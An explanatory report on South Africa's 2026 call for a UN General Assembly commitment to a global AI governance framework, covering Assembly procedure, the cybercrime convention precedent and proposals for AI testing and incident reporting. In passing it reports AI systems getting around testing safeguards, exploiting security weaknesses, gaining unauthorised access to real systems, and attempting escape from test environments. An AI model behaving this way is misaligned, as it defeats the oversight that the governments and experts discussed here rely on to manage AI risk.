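# South Africa's request that the UN General Assembly commit states to a global AI governance framework

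## The request, and how the General Assembly can commit states

On 22 September 2026 SAnews, the South African government's news agency, published an interview with Mxolisi Sizo Nkosi, the country's ambassador to the United Nations. Nkosi said that the UN General Assembly should issue a statement committing the world's governments to develop a framework for the global governance of artificial intelligence. All 193 UN member states have one vote each in the General Assembly, whose 81st yearly session had just begun in New York. AI governance means the laws, standards and institutions through which governments and others steer how people build and use AI. According to *UN Opens Historic Debate on Global AI Governance*, a page from the UN's economic and social department, a 2024 UN count found that 118 countries belonged to none of the major AI governance initiatives and only seven, all of them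 developed, belonged to every one.

Molobela (2026), in *SA calls for global guardrails on artificial intelligence at UNGA81*, quotes Ambassador Nkosi as wanting a statement from the session "committing the international community to the development of a framework" for governing AI globally. His quoted reasons concern AI's dangers. He said AI could have a devastating impact if there are no guardrails to guide its operation, development and spread. He added that technology companies had themselves called for slower development because of what he described as uncontrolled models and "some rogue behaviour by AI systems". The article also links AI to global inequality and to the question of who has the capacity to govern the technology, but those lines are the reporter's.

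Nkosi named no legal form for the statement and offered no draft, partner government or date. He was much more exact about his plan for an International Panel on Inequality. *New York abuzz as SA prepares to advance multilateral agenda at UNGA81* (Molobela, 2026), a preview of the week that SAnews had run some forty minutes earlier, included both the AI sentence and the details of this plan. South Africa, Norway, Spain and Brazil would host a launch on 23 September, ask governments to endorse a vision statement, and then seek an Assembly resolution to establish the panel. Nkosi also counted the AI statement among his "apex priorities", but he didn't say how South Africa would pursue it. South Africa may have expected to support a text that somebody else would bring, or it may not yet have decided, but the interview doesn't make this clear.

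South Africa was more specific elsewhere. Xinhua's *South Africa calls for inclusive BRICS AI framework* (2026) reports that on 13 September President Cyril Ramaphosa had proposed to the BRICS group of emerging economies an international mechanism for the scientific evaluation of AI. On 21 September he signed the Call for Control, a Finnish and Norwegian appeal on the most capable AI models. Nkosi's request to the Assembly included neither the mechanism nor the appeal.

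A global AI governance framework would set out what governments or companies should do, such as testing a model before release or reporting an accident. States that commit to developing one agree only to work out its contents. One government could agree in good faith while hoping for a treaty with inspectors, and another while hoping for two pages of principles. This makes the commitment easier to get but less useful at first. How useful it becomes depends on what states attach to it, and the Assembly's procedures matter a good deal here.

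### What the Assembly can produce

Every state's vote counts equally in the General Assembly, so Nauru's counts as much as China's. No state has a veto there, whereas five do in the Security Council (Better World Campaign, *UN System, Explained*, 2025). A session opens in September and lasts a year, according to *The GA Handbook* (Ruder, Nakano and Aeschlimann, 2017), a guide that Switzerland's UN mission published for other delegations. The busiest period ends with the Christmas break. "This General Assembly", in Nkosi's phrase, therefore formally has until September 2027 to produce a statement, though its committees do most of their work by December.

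The best-known event of the session is the general debate, which in 2026 ran from 22 to 28 September. Despite its name, it is a series of speeches by leaders and ministers, and it does not by itself produce a negotiated text. Even if all 193 members had asked for a global AI framework, their speeches would have been useful evidence of what governments want but would not have jointly committed them to anything.

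The General Assembly divides much of its agenda among six Main Committees, where states negotiate draft texts. The First Committee handles disarmament and international security; the Second, economic and financial matters; the Third, social, humanitarian and cultural matters; the Fourth, decolonization and some special political questions; the Fifth, the budget; and the Sixth, law. The plenary, a formal meeting of the full Assembly, must confirm any draft a committee agrees on. Sponsors can also take some drafts straight to the plenary.

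Under the procedure in the United Nations' *Action Phase*, a guide to how the Assembly makes decisions, any member state can submit a draft under an item on the Assembly's agenda once that agenda has been adopted. South Africa therefore needed no one's permission to start. The sponsor submits a signed text with a list of its first co-sponsors. The UN Secretariat needs at least three days to process it, and delegations normally get a further day with the text before they act on it.

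The General Assembly can adopt a text by vote or by consensus, meaning that no delegation formally objects, and it strongly prefers consensus. The World Federation of United Nations Associations' *General Assembly Simulation Handbook* (2025) reports that the Assembly adopted 72% of resolutions without a vote in the then most recent session. Because a single objection blocks consensus, each delegation has something close to a veto for as long as the sponsors insist on consensus. That power weakens if the sponsors are willing to call a vote. The United Nations guide explains that a delegation that holds out too long may provoke a vote, lose it, and also lose the concessions it had won in the talks.

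On most subjects, the General Assembly decides by a simple majority of the states that vote yes or no, so abstentions don't count. Questions of international peace and security and budgetary questions need two-thirds, and the Assembly can add other subjects to that list by simple majority. Presenting AI as a threat to international security may be the best way to get ministers to listen, but it also gives opponents a reason to argue that the draft needs two-thirds of the votes.

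Several kinds of outcome can follow from all this, and they differ in who has to agree.

| Outcome | Who has to agree | What it commits anyone to |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | All states, by consensus, or a majority of those voting | Recommends action to states; can instruct the UN's own bodies |
| Declaration annexed to a resolution | The same, usually after long talks in search of consensus | A political promise by states, normally with no legal duty |
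| Decision | The same | Usually procedure, such as carrying talks over to a later session |
| Statement or summary by a presiding officer | The presiding officer | No state |
| Joint statement by a group of states | The states that sign | Those states, politically |
| Treaty that the Assembly adopts and opens for signature | The Assembly adopts the text; each state then decides whether to join | The states that join, legally, once the treaty is in force |

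Under Article 10 of the UN Charter, the General Assembly can only make recommendations, and it has no means of enforcing them, as WFUNA (2026) explains in a handbook for student delegates. The Assembly adopted 331 resolutions in its 78th session, so a resolution on AI would be one of many.

The exception is the UN's internal affairs, which the Assembly controls, and it matters more for Nkosi's request than the rule does. The Assembly approves the UN budget, sets each member's share, creates committees and tells the Secretary-General what to organise. A resolution cannot oblige France to license AI models, but it can oblige the UN Secretariat to book a room, hire interpreters and convene a drafting committee that France may attend or ignore. Resolutions usually show this difference in their verbs. The Assembly "urges" or "encourages" states to act, but it "decides" to set up a body and "requests"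 work from the Secretary-General. A bare statement of intent would cost almost nothing, but such work costs money, and the Fifth Committee must have the chance to examine the cost before the Assembly votes.

Even a bare statement can influence later resolutions. UN negotiators rely heavily on "agreed language", phrases from earlier resolutions that they fall back on when they can't agree on new ones. Ruder and colleagues add that language adopted by consensus carries more weight than language adopted by vote. If states accepted the words "develop a global framework", later drafters could reuse them, and a government that wanted them out would have to explain why it had changed its mind.

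Nkosi asked for a "statement", which is a loose word, but he wanted it to commit the international community, and a presiding officer cannot do that. The President of the Assembly has no vote in it. Molobela (2026) reported in *UNGA81 President Rahman calls for action to rebuild trust in UN* that Khalilur Rahman, President for the 81st session, warned when he opened the general debate that AI "could affect human survival". His warning was as grave as anything South Africa said, but it committed no government to anything. A joint appeal by like-minded states would also fall short, because it represents only its signatories and does not come from the Assembly. The minimum that would fit Nkosi's words is a resolution, or a declaration annexed to one, in which states say they will develop a framework. The most would be a negotiating mandate, which is a resolution that sets up a body and a timetable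 for drafting an international agreement.

### A mandate at work: the cybercrime convention

The Assembly has given such a mandate on a digital subject before. Resolution 74/247 started the talks that led to the UN Convention against Cybercrime, and its history gives some idea of what South Africa would face if it pressed for the stronger version.

Russia drafted the resolution. In the Third Committee, the United States, Finland (for the European Union) and Canada (also for Australia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, New Zealand and Norway) explained their votes, according to the committee's report to the UN General Assembly. The committee then sent the draft to the plenary, where American and European objections continued, according to Gulf Today's *UN gives green light to draft treaty to combat cybercrime* (2019). The UN General Assembly's voting record shows that the plenary adopted the resolution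 on 27 December 2019 by 79 votes to 60, with 33 abstentions.

Only 139 states voted yes or no, so 70 votes were enough to win. The 79 states in favour made up 57% of those 139 and 41% of the UN's membership. Had the two-thirds rule applied, the sponsors would have needed 93 votes, and the mandate would have failed. A minority of the UN's members can therefore start a treaty negotiation over the objections of the United States and the whole European Union if enough other states abstain or stay away.

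The UN General Assembly's *Countering the use of information and communications technologies for criminal purposes* (2019) is three pages long, mostly preamble, and the preamble already mentions the risk that criminals will misuse artificial intelligence. Six numbered paragraphs follow. In the second, which is the most important, the Assembly "decides to establish" a committee of government experts, open to all states, to write a comprehensive international convention. The third schedules a three-day organizational session in New York in August 2020, where the committee is to agree on an outline and working methods to submit to the Assembly for approval. The Assembly then asks the Secretary-General to find the resources within the UN's budget, and invites donor countries to help developing ones take part, including by paying for travel. It sets no deadline for finishing the treaty and does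 not list the crimes the treaty should cover.

The committee's organizational session was delayed until May 2021. On 26 May, seventeen months after the mandate, the UN General Assembly (2021) adopted a second resolution, 75/282, on how the talks would proceed. The United Nations reported that delegates adopted it unanimously after approving three amendments, two of them by recorded vote.

Negotiating the substance took three more years. The committee approved a draft convention at a concluding session that ended on 9 August 2024 and recommended it to the Assembly (United Nations, 2024). The Assembly adopted the convention through resolution 79/243 on 24 December 2024, this time without a vote. The process had taken three days less than five years from the mandate.

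Adoption still bound no state, because a treaty binds only the states that formally join it. The convention opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. A state signs to signal that it means to join, but ratification, usually after approval by a national parliament, creates the legal duty. The treaty's official status list, the United Nations' *Convention des Nations Unies contre la cybercriminalité*, showed 79 signatories in July 2026. According to the listed dates, 72 of them signed in Hanoi, including South Africa and the European Union. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists sixteen more signatures by 25 September, thirteen of them in the week Nkosi's interview appeared. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) puts the total at 96 by 4 December.

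Only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Viet Nam had ratified the convention, which enters into force ninety days after the fortieth ratification. South Africa has signed but not ratified it. The convention is still not in force almost seven years after the vote that started the process.

This history also gives some reason for optimism. The negotiation began with only a slim majority, but nobody blocked the final text. The European Union objected to the mandate in 2019 but signed on the first day, as did Australia. Canada followed in July 2026 and Norway on 25 September. Once a negotiation exists, governments that opposed it have a strong reason to join and shape it, and some come to support the text they helped write.

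Russia, the sponsor, had wanted a treaty against "extremism", "subversion" and "discrediting the authorities", as Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* recounts. It got one about hacking and fraud, which it now intends to ratify with reservations. Winning the vote had only started a negotiation, and every participant had a say in the result. South Africa would face the same risk, since a mandate to develop an AI framework might produce one with much less about danger, or much less about development, than Pretoria had in mind.

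States can keep arguing after they agree on a treaty's text. Anjum and Abdalla (2026) report in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* that in January 2026 states failed to agree on rules for the body that will oversee the convention, because they could not settle what part civil society groups should play in it. Some governments already want to add to the convention, although it is untested. China has proposed making it an offence to spread false information intentionally with AI, and Russia's draft covers the criminal use of AI, among other things. The EU, Norway, Britain and New Zealand have answered that a new technology does not by itself justify new treaty duties, or that states should first show a gap in existing law. States could make much the same argument against a general AI framework.

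The United States, which voted against the mandate, has not signed the convention. Its absence is a serious gap in the cybercrime convention and could be a larger one in an AI treaty, because American companies build many of the most capable models and the treaty would not bind the government best placed to regulate them. The General Assembly, where each state has one vote, can start a negotiation but cannot make the states most important to a treaty's success join it.

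One case is not enough to predict how long AI talks would take. States were openly divided over the cybercrime negotiations from the outset, and the talks lost more than a year before they properly started. Negotiations with a less contested mandate might move faster. Still, five years is a long time in AI, and the chatbots that brought the technology to wide public attention did not exist when the Assembly voted in 2019.

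### What the UN already had on AI

When Nkosi made the request, the Assembly had already adopted two resolutions on the non-military use of AI, both in 2024 and without a vote. The United States led the first, in March, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. China led the second, in July, on capacity-building, which means helping countries obtain the computing power, skills and data they need to use and oversee AI. The Better World Campaign, an American group that supports the UN, describes the Assembly's work on safe AI as "setting standards" and traces it to a framework that the members of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted in 2021. These standards are only recommendations, so a government that disregards them breaks no law.

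Leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact next, in September 2024, as an annex to a wider agreement, the Pact for the Future. It is therefore a declaration of the kind in the table above, a political promise that is not legally binding. In it, governments agreed to create two new UN bodies for AI. They kept that promise in August 2025, when the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 and established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

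This is a more encouraging precedent for South Africa than the cybercrime convention. A non-binding commitment led the Assembly to establish both bodies in under a year, and both were at work by July 2026. But the task was modest, since neither body would have any power over states, and, more importantly, it was definite. Anyone could check whether the two bodies existed, which would be harder to do with "a framework".

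The Panel, which has 40 expert members, assesses evidence and makes no rules. It released its first assessment just before the Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to Geness (2026) in *UN Dialogue on AI will write rules, Africa cannot be a spectator*. The Dialogue is a forum open to all states, and companies, researchers and civil society also attend. Its purposes, which UN DESA sets out together with the Panel's, are to share good practice, help different countries' AI rules work together, report on major AI incidents and supply impartial scientific advice. States can do all of this indefinitely without agreeing to any obligations. Geness, who works for the software company SAP, nevertheless expected the Dialogue to write rules, as his title shows.

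The Assembly took up AI once more before Nkosi spoke, when it finished a twenty-year review of its work on the information society in December 2025. According to Channel Africa's *UN pledges action to close digital divides and strengthen AI safeguards*, the outcome document strongly emphasized responsible AI governance and encouraged partnerships to build AI capacity in developing countries. The document built on the Compact and looked ahead to the Panel and the Dialogue.

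By July 2026, UN members had promised to cooperate on safe AI and to help poorer countries build capacity. They had the Panel to report on the evidence and the annual Dialogue to discuss it. No UN body had the job of drafting a general agreement on AI, and there was no deadline for producing one. Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's envoy on technology, called the Panel and the Dialogue "building blocks of a new architecture", and whether Nkosi's statement would add anything depends largely on how one interprets that phrase. Governments content with the two bodies can say that the framework is already under construction and needs no further promise, while those that want rules can reply that states have not yet agreed to build anything further on them.

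## What South Africa said the framework should contain

Nkosi did not say what the framework should contain. The closest South Africa came to a list was Ramaphosa's *Statement during session on Shaping the Future for Inclusive Global Growth*, delivered at the BRICS summit in New Delhi on 13 September 2026, nine days before Nkosi's interview was published. Ramaphosa talked mainly about how to keep powerful AI under control. Ronald Lamola, the foreign minister, focused on Africa's part in making the rules when he spoke in the General Assembly's general debate on 24 September. Neither was describing the framework Nkosi had in mind, so using their speeches to fill in his request takes some guesswork, but they are the best evidence of what South Africa wanted.

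### Ramaphosa's case for outside control

AI took up only part of Ramaphosa's speech, which also covered climate disasters, minerals, vaccines and development finance. He first said that AI could help to reduce poverty and inequality if people used it responsibly. He then described the dangers by citing developers' own warnings about systems that could carry out advanced cyber operations, help develop biological weapons, act autonomously, manipulate people, and enable mass surveillance. He said the developers also warned of lost jobs and, ultimately, of systems that people might find difficult to control.

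Citing AI companies' own warnings is a good approach for the president of a country that builds none of the leading models. Companies rarely tell the public that their product might help somebody make a biological weapon, so such warnings deserve attention. Ramaphosa agreed with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that AI companies should face formal external checks, audits and "government authority". SAnews wrote "government oversight", but the wording in the official text is stronger, since an authority can forbid things as well as watch them. Ramaphosa added that such control is normal in aviation, pharmaceuticals, nuclear power and finance.

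Ramaphosa's conclusion holds up fairly well even if the companies are exaggerating their warnings, because independent experts with access to the models are the people most likely to find out. The companies may have reasons to exaggerate, since calling a product dangerously powerful also advertises its power, and strict rules burden a rich company less than a small rival.

The comparison with other industries has a different weakness, which is that national regulators do most of the regulating in all four of his examples. International bodies set standards for aircraft, but national authorities ground unsafe planes. On its own, then, the comparison supports an American regulator for American AI companies and a Chinese one for Chinese companies. The argument for a global framework also depends on the worst harms from AI crossing borders. South Africa can ban an unsafe aircraft from its airports,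 but it can't ban a pandemic that somebody engineered abroad with the help of an AI model, and it has no say in how the developer tested that model. This is probably the best reason for a country in South Africa's position to want international rules. Ramaphosa came close to giving it when he told a BRICS audience that technology must never outrun "our capacity to understand it, supervise it and control it", since "our" had to include countries with no major AI company to supervise.

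### The five elements

South Africa proposed that BRICS establish an "international mechanism for the independent scientific evaluation of AI". According to SAnews' *SA calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026), Ramaphosa wanted it backed by principles of human control, mandatory reporting of serious incidents, safeguards that grow stronger as capability increases, and investment in developing countries' own AI capacity. He covered all four in one sentence, which leaves most of the practical questions open.

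"Scientific evaluation" could mean that experts review the research on AI and report to governments, as the UN's Scientific Panel already does, or that they test particular models. Ramaphosa's comparison with medicines suggests testing, because regulators approve a new drug based on tests of that drug. A tester might give a model a practice computer network and see how far it can break in without help. Biologists might judge whether its answers would be of real use to a beginner trying to make a dangerous virus. The results would show what the model can do, but someone would still have to decide what level of capability is unacceptable.

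Testing also depends on access. Anyone can send questions to a model on public sale, but that version comes with the company's safeguards. To learn what the model could do without them, or to test it before release, an outsider usually needs the company's cooperation. A BRICS body could not require anything of Anthropic, whose chief executive Ramaphosa had just cited, because the United States is not a member. The body might get good access to Chinese models if Beijing told its companies to cooperate. But China would then be helping to run the mechanism while its companies were among the main ones tested, and other governments might doubt that the results were independent.

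The human-control principles have a history in the debate about autonomous weapons, where "meaningful human control" means roughly that a person should make the decision to use force, with enough time and information to make it properly. For civilian AI, similar principles might require a person to approve certain decisions, such as cutting off a town's electricity or refusing somebody a pension, and to be able to stop the system. An official who clicks "approve" four hundred times a day would not be exercising meaningful control. Such principles would do less about the last danger on Ramaphosa's list, that systems might become hard to control, because an approval step only works on a system that waits for approval. Testing and safeguards would matter more for that danger.

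Incident reporting is where Ramaphosa went most clearly beyond what the UN already had, since nobody has a duty to bring an incident to the Global Dialogue. Mandatory reporting needs a definition of a serious incident, a person or company who must report it, a deadline, and somebody to receive the report. A serious incident is hard to define. Criminals using a chatbot to shut down a hospital's computers would surely count, but it is less clear whether a model trying and failing to get out of a test environment would. Aviation offers a useful precedent. Airlines report serious near misses as well as crashes, because near misses teach many of the same lessons without loss of life.

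Confidentiality would be another problem. AI companies would probably report more if rivals and lawyers couldn't read the reports. But South Africa would learn little from reports that only American or Chinese officials could see, so it would need some way to get the findings. BRICS cannot pass laws, so each member would have to require its own companies to report.

Some AI companies already have policies of testing their models for specific dangerous abilities and strengthening safeguards once a model has one. Governments could also tie their rules to capability. A model that can summarise a report might face no special rules, while one that could help an amateur attack a power station might need strong security against theft, checks on its users, and perhaps a licence. This spares most developers the cost of the strictest rules. It also gives a lot of power to whoever sets the capability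 levels, and Ramaphosa didn't propose any levels or say who should set them.

He also did not say what should happen if a company built a model for which no known safeguard was good enough. A Daily Maverick report, carried as allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026), set his speech beside public calls by several top AI executives for a worldwide slowdown. None of the five elements is a pause, but South Africa's wording of this one fits two very different policies. It could be read as requiring a company to hold back a model until a good enough safeguard exists, or as letting the company release it with the best protection available.

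The last element was "simultaneous investment in sovereign AI capacity" for developing economies. This could mean data centres and the electricity to run them, specialised chips, trained engineers, and data in African languages. "Sovereign" suggests that a country should control these things itself and not depend on a foreign company that could raise its prices or leave. A country might run somebody else's model on its own computers or train one from scratch, at enormously different costs. *Ramaphosa Backs China's Brics AI plan, warns against risks* (Patel, 2026) reports that Ramaphosa supported a Chinese plan at the same summit. Channel Africa's *SA President backs China’s proposal for BRICS AI ecosystem* says the plan is for an AI ecosystem within BRICS, which may be one way he hoped to get the capacity.

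"Simultaneous" may be the most political word in the proposal. Developing countries have reason to worry that they will take on duties at once and wait years for the money, a complaint they have made in climate talks. Ramaphosa made the investment part of the deal by asking for it at the same time as the safeguards. He did not say who would pay. In the same speech, he supported a gradual expansion of the New Development Bank, which the BRICS countries founded, but he did not connect the bank to AI.

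### Can states control AI and spread it at the same time?

Most of these elements support one another. Tests show what a model can do and therefore which safeguards it needs, and incident reports show where the tests went wrong. Investment in national capacity is harder to fit in, because South Africa wanted tighter control over dangerous models but also wanted more countries to be able to build and run AI. A sceptic could say that these aims conflict, since the second would spread the technology that the first is meant to contain.

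This objection fails for most uses of AI. A program that reads chest X-rays in a rural clinic or advises maize farmers has nothing like the abilities that worried Ramaphosa, and it would face very few safeguards if safeguards rise with capability. Control also requires some national capacity. A government without its own engineers and computers cannot repeat a safety test, so it has to trust the company or another government. If South Africa spent part of the investment on a good testing laboratory, it would improve both its national capacity and its control over AI.

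The objection is stronger for very capable models that anyone can download. Some companies, including several in China, publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model. For a poorer country, this is probably the cheapest way to have a capable model under its own control. But the developer can't take the weights back, and users can remove many of the safeguards. A strict rule for powerful models might therefore forbid developers to publish their weights, which would cut off South Africa's cheapest source of sovereign capacity.

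This conflict gets worse over time because a given level of capability gets cheaper to reach. A university in Pretoria might, some years from now, cross a threshold that only a few rich companies cross today. If governments keep the threshold where it is, the rules will increasingly fall on newcomers, many of them in developing countries. If they raise it to keep up with the best models, they will stop regulating abilities that they once thought dangerous and that may be just as dangerous still. States could reduce the problem by reviewing the thresholds regularly and lowering the requirements when defences improve, but they could not eliminate it, and South Africa would have to decide which risk concerned it more.

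Sovereignty and inspection can also conflict. Independent testers need the right to examine systems and ask difficult questions, and a government that has just paid for a sovereign AI system may not want foreigners to examine it. South Africa would have to accept the same outside checks on its own future models that it wants for American ones. Ramaphosa did not say in his speech that it would agree to this, though nothing he said suggests that it would refuse.

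States have made a similar bargain before. In the nuclear non-proliferation treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, they got a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would pursue disarmament. Few countries have acquired the bomb since, but many of those without it complain that the nuclear powers never kept their side. SAnews' *UN reform critical to restoring trust in multilateralism* (2026) quotes a passage on disarmament in which Lamola reminded the Assembly that South Africa was the only country to have voluntarily dismantled its nuclear weapons programme. He drew no lesson for AI, but an obvious one would be that a promise of investment needs sums and dates in the text, because powerful states find it easier to enforce duties on others than to keep their own promises.

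### Lamola's speech to the Assembly

Lamola's national statement was South Africa's main chance to tell all 193 UN members what it wanted from them. SAnews' *Inequality threatens promise of development and democracy* (2026) mostly reports his remarks on inequality, debt, development and climate finance. He raised AI in connection with Africa's minerals. He said that Africa had the world's largest reserves of critical minerals, which modern industries need and cannot easily replace, and a young population ready to process them at home and to work on AI research and innovation. He then called for Africa to have a stronger role in shaping global AI governance.

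Foreign news agencies understood the speech the same way. The Spanish agency EFE, in ABC Color's *Sudáfrica reclama para África un papel en la gestión de minerales críticos* (2026), reported that South Africa wanted a role for Africa in managing its minerals and in setting the rules on AI. A report with the Portuguese agency Lusa, Executive Digest's *África do Sul reivindica para África um papel na definição das regras* (2026), also paired the two demands.

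The economic worry about minerals also applies to AI. Two weeks earlier, Ramaphosa had told a BRICS business forum that Africa could not go on supplying minerals while "value addition and manufacturing take place elsewhere" (SAnews, *President Ramaphosa calls on BRICS to reshape global economic patterns*, 2026). With AI, Africa could end up supplying data and customers and buying the finished product from abroad. This is a serious argument for investment and for a say in the rules, but it is less clear that minerals belong in the framework itself. Neither Lamola nor Ramaphosa is reported to have proposed including them, and doing so would bring mining and trade disputes into talks that would already be difficult.

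Nothing in these reports suggests that Lamola repeated Nkosi's call for the Assembly to commit states to a framework, though he did directly ask it to support the inequality panel. By 1 October, Channel Africa's *SA calls for Africa to be involved in AI research, governance*, a round-up of leaders' remarks on AI, described South Africa's position as a call for African participation. It credited Singapore with suggesting a possible UN convention.

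This may not mean much, because ministers have limited time at the podium and diplomats can pursue an idea in committee that their minister never mentioned. But other governments use national statements to learn what a country cares about most. If South Africa's partners went by the coverage of Lamola's speech, they would have learned that South Africa wanted Africa to take part when states made rules for AI, but not that it wanted the Assembly to promise a framework that session.

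Participation is also easier to grant than Ramaphosa's five elements. Africa already has a formal place in the Global Dialogue, but many governments lack the staff and expertise to use it well. A demand for participation therefore adds little unless it comes with the investment Ramaphosa asked for or a negotiation in which African votes count.

Lamola's wider argument helps explain why South Africa would want that negotiation held in the General Assembly. He complained that Africa had no permanent seat on the Security Council, although 70% of the Council's resolutions over the past decade concerned conflicts on the continent. Africa is much stronger in the Assembly, where its 54 states make up 28% of the members. If they voted together on AI, their votes would equal more than two-thirds of the 79 that carried the cybercrime mandate. They have no comparable strength in a meeting of the countries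 that build the leading models.

### What remained open

Some of the vagueness made sense. Governments that agree on incident reporting may disagree about licences, and a country that publishes a full design too early can lose supporters before it has any. But a government that leaves the details blank lets others fill them in. South Africa had gone only this far on the main questions by the end of September:

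| Question | The nearest South Africa came to an answer | What it did not say |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Incident reporting should be mandatory, which implies binding rules somewhere | Whether it wanted a treaty, matching national laws or a political declaration |
| Institution | BRICS should set up an evaluation mechanism | Whether the UN should have one too, or how the two would relate |
| Thresholds | Safeguards should rise with capability | Which abilities matter, and who measures them |
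| Enforcement | Companies should be subject to government authority | What happens to a company that hides an incident, or a state that turns testers away |
| Funding | Investment should come at the same time as safeguards | How much, from whom and on what terms |
| Timetable | The Assembly should make its commitment at the 81st session | When states should finish the framework |

The most important gap for the request to the Assembly is the institution. Ramaphosa may have seen BRICS as a starting point that other countries would join later, in which case the BRICS mechanism could grow into part of a UN framework. He may also have wanted something that developing countries could set up without waiting for Washington, in which case it might compete with a UN framework. He signed the Call for Control eight days later, which makes it more likely that he wanted something wider than BRICS, but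 it is not clear from this how he would have connected the BRICS mechanism to a wider arrangement.

### How long South Africa had wanted this

By the time of Nkosi's request in 2026, South Africa had supported the general idea of a global framework for more than a year. In July 2025 Ramaphosa attended the BRICS summit in Rio de Janeiro, where leaders issued a joint statement calling for one, as ITWeb Africa reported. The statement covered only non-military AI and let countries apply the guidelines through their own national frameworks. That September the BRICS foreign ministers called for AI governance under the United Nations, with meaningful participation by developing countries, according to SAnews' *BRICS calls for inclusive global AI governance* (2025). Nkosi's request for an Assembly commitment at that session was more definite than these group statements.

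South Africa had not pushed the idea very hard when speaking only for itself. Three days before the BRICS ministers met, Ramaphosa (2025) spoke to the Assembly about debt, trade, climate change, Gaza, Security Council reform and other subjects, but did not mention AI (*Statement by President Cyril Ramaphosa on the occasion of the General Debate*).

AI had a larger place in South Africa's presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, that same year. South Africa set up a task force on AI, data governance and innovation for sustainable development. The third session of the leaders' summit in November covered critical minerals, decent work and artificial intelligence together, according to *Modi–Ramaphosa mega meet*. So when Lamola paired minerals and AI in 2026, he was following an agenda South Africa had already used. The African Union's 2024 continental AI strategy similarly emphasised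 African skills, data and infrastructure, though it also dealt with risks. South Africa's alarm about uncontrollable systems appears to be newer than its concern with capacity and participation.

That alarm seems to have grown quickly. On 5 August 2026 Lamola set out South Africa's plans for the coming Assembly session. SAnews' *South Africa to champion UN reform, multilateralism at General Assembly* (2026) reports his remarks on international law, Security Council reform and the choice of a new Secretary-General, but none on AI. Seven weeks later Nkosi counted an AI statement among his top priorities. Ramaphosa and Nkosi both pointed to warnings from the AI companies, so the executives' calls for a slowdown are a likely cause of the change. If so, that would also help explain why South Africa made the request without a draft or partners, since it would have had little time to prepare.

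The South African government was still working out its own approach to AI, and reportedly withdrew a draft national policy in 2026. A country does not need a national policy to propose an international one, and a government that cannot regulate foreign developers by itself has more reason than most to ask for help. This weakens the criticism that South Africa wanted rules for the whole world before it had settled its own. The lack of a settled policy would matter more once talks began, because South African diplomats would need to know which systems their government considered dangerous and what it was willing to require of its own companies. If the talks produced a duty to report incidents, the government would also need the legal power to receive the reports and the expertise to understand them.

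## Governments that want an international institution or a treaty

By late November 2026, South Africa and thirty-one other states had signed the Call for Control, an appeal that Finland and Norway launched on 21 September, the day before SAnews published Nkosi's interview. Türkiye and Singapore signed at the launch, and within a week both had raised the idea of a UN treaty on AI.

### The Call for Control

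The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the full text of the leaders' statement. The leaders wrote that capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards, exploited security weaknesses and gained access to real-world systems without permission. They also cited scientists and executives who warn that development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks. Nkosi gave much the same reasons in his interview.

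The signatories want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to assess the risks. But testing is mandatory in the usual sense only when a government requires it, and the signatories did not promise to pass laws. A company can make a test compulsory for its own staff, but it can also drop the rule when a rival is about to release a better model. Some signatories already have such a law, the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents. "Before deployment" probably means before public release. If so, a company could use a dangerous model inside its own laboratory for months before anyone outside had tested it.

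Governments and regional organisations would coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. Without common standards, Norway and Singapore might test the same model in different ways and reach different verdicts, and the developer could then cite the more favourable one. Shared reporting would help address South Africa's concern that only American or Chinese officials hear of some incidents. But the signatories left out the word "mandatory" here, which Ramaphosa had used for incident reports at the BRICS summit eight days earlier.

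They also want countries in every region to have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. This would mainly help developing countries judge other people's AI, which is less than Ramaphosa had asked for. He wanted investment so that these countries could have their own AI.

The most ambitious demand is for an international institution with three jobs. It would set standards, such as which tests a model must pass. It would "enable verification", which means helping to check that companies and governments have kept their promises. The word "enable" leaves open whether the institution would send its own inspectors or only help national agencies inspect. It would also convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold, a level of ability that governments have agreed to treat as dangerous.

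Suppose states decided that a model had crossed such a threshold once it could carry out a serious cyberattack without human help. Someone would first have to test for this ability, and the developer might be the only one able to do so. The institution would then call governments together, but their meeting would settle nothing unless they had already agreed what should follow. A government could attend, express alarm and let its company carry on, and the power to convene governments would not allow the institution to stop it. The meeting would still be worth having, because governments that learn of a danger together are more likely to respond together.

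The signatories ask UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and to "explore creating" this institution. States could discuss the idea for years, or reject it after two meetings, and still have done everything the Call requires. Some press coverage made the demand sound much firmer. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), an AFP story, reported that the leaders had urged "binding safety measures", but the word "binding" does not appear in the Call.

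On the Monday, South Africa endorsed the Call, a fairly detailed but tentative text. On the Tuesday its ambassador, Nkosi, asked states to commit themselves to developing a framework. His request was firmer than the Call but much less detailed, since he mentioned no institution, tests or thresholds. A draft resolution committing states to the Call's contents would have been a serious proposal, but South Africa is not known to have offered one.

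### Who signed

Twenty-two leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission signed at the launch. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, which may be why some reports counted 21 countries. Eleven of the countries were European: Norway, Finland, Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia, Germany, the Netherlands, Ireland, Spain and Moldova. The others were Türkiye, Australia, Canada, Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa.

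South Africa and Kenya were the only African signatories, and no Latin American or Caribbean state signed. Of South Africa's partners in BRICS, the group to which Ramaphosa had just proposed an evaluation mechanism, only the United Arab Emirates signed at the launch. This list of signatories would make it hard to present the Call as a demand of the developing world.

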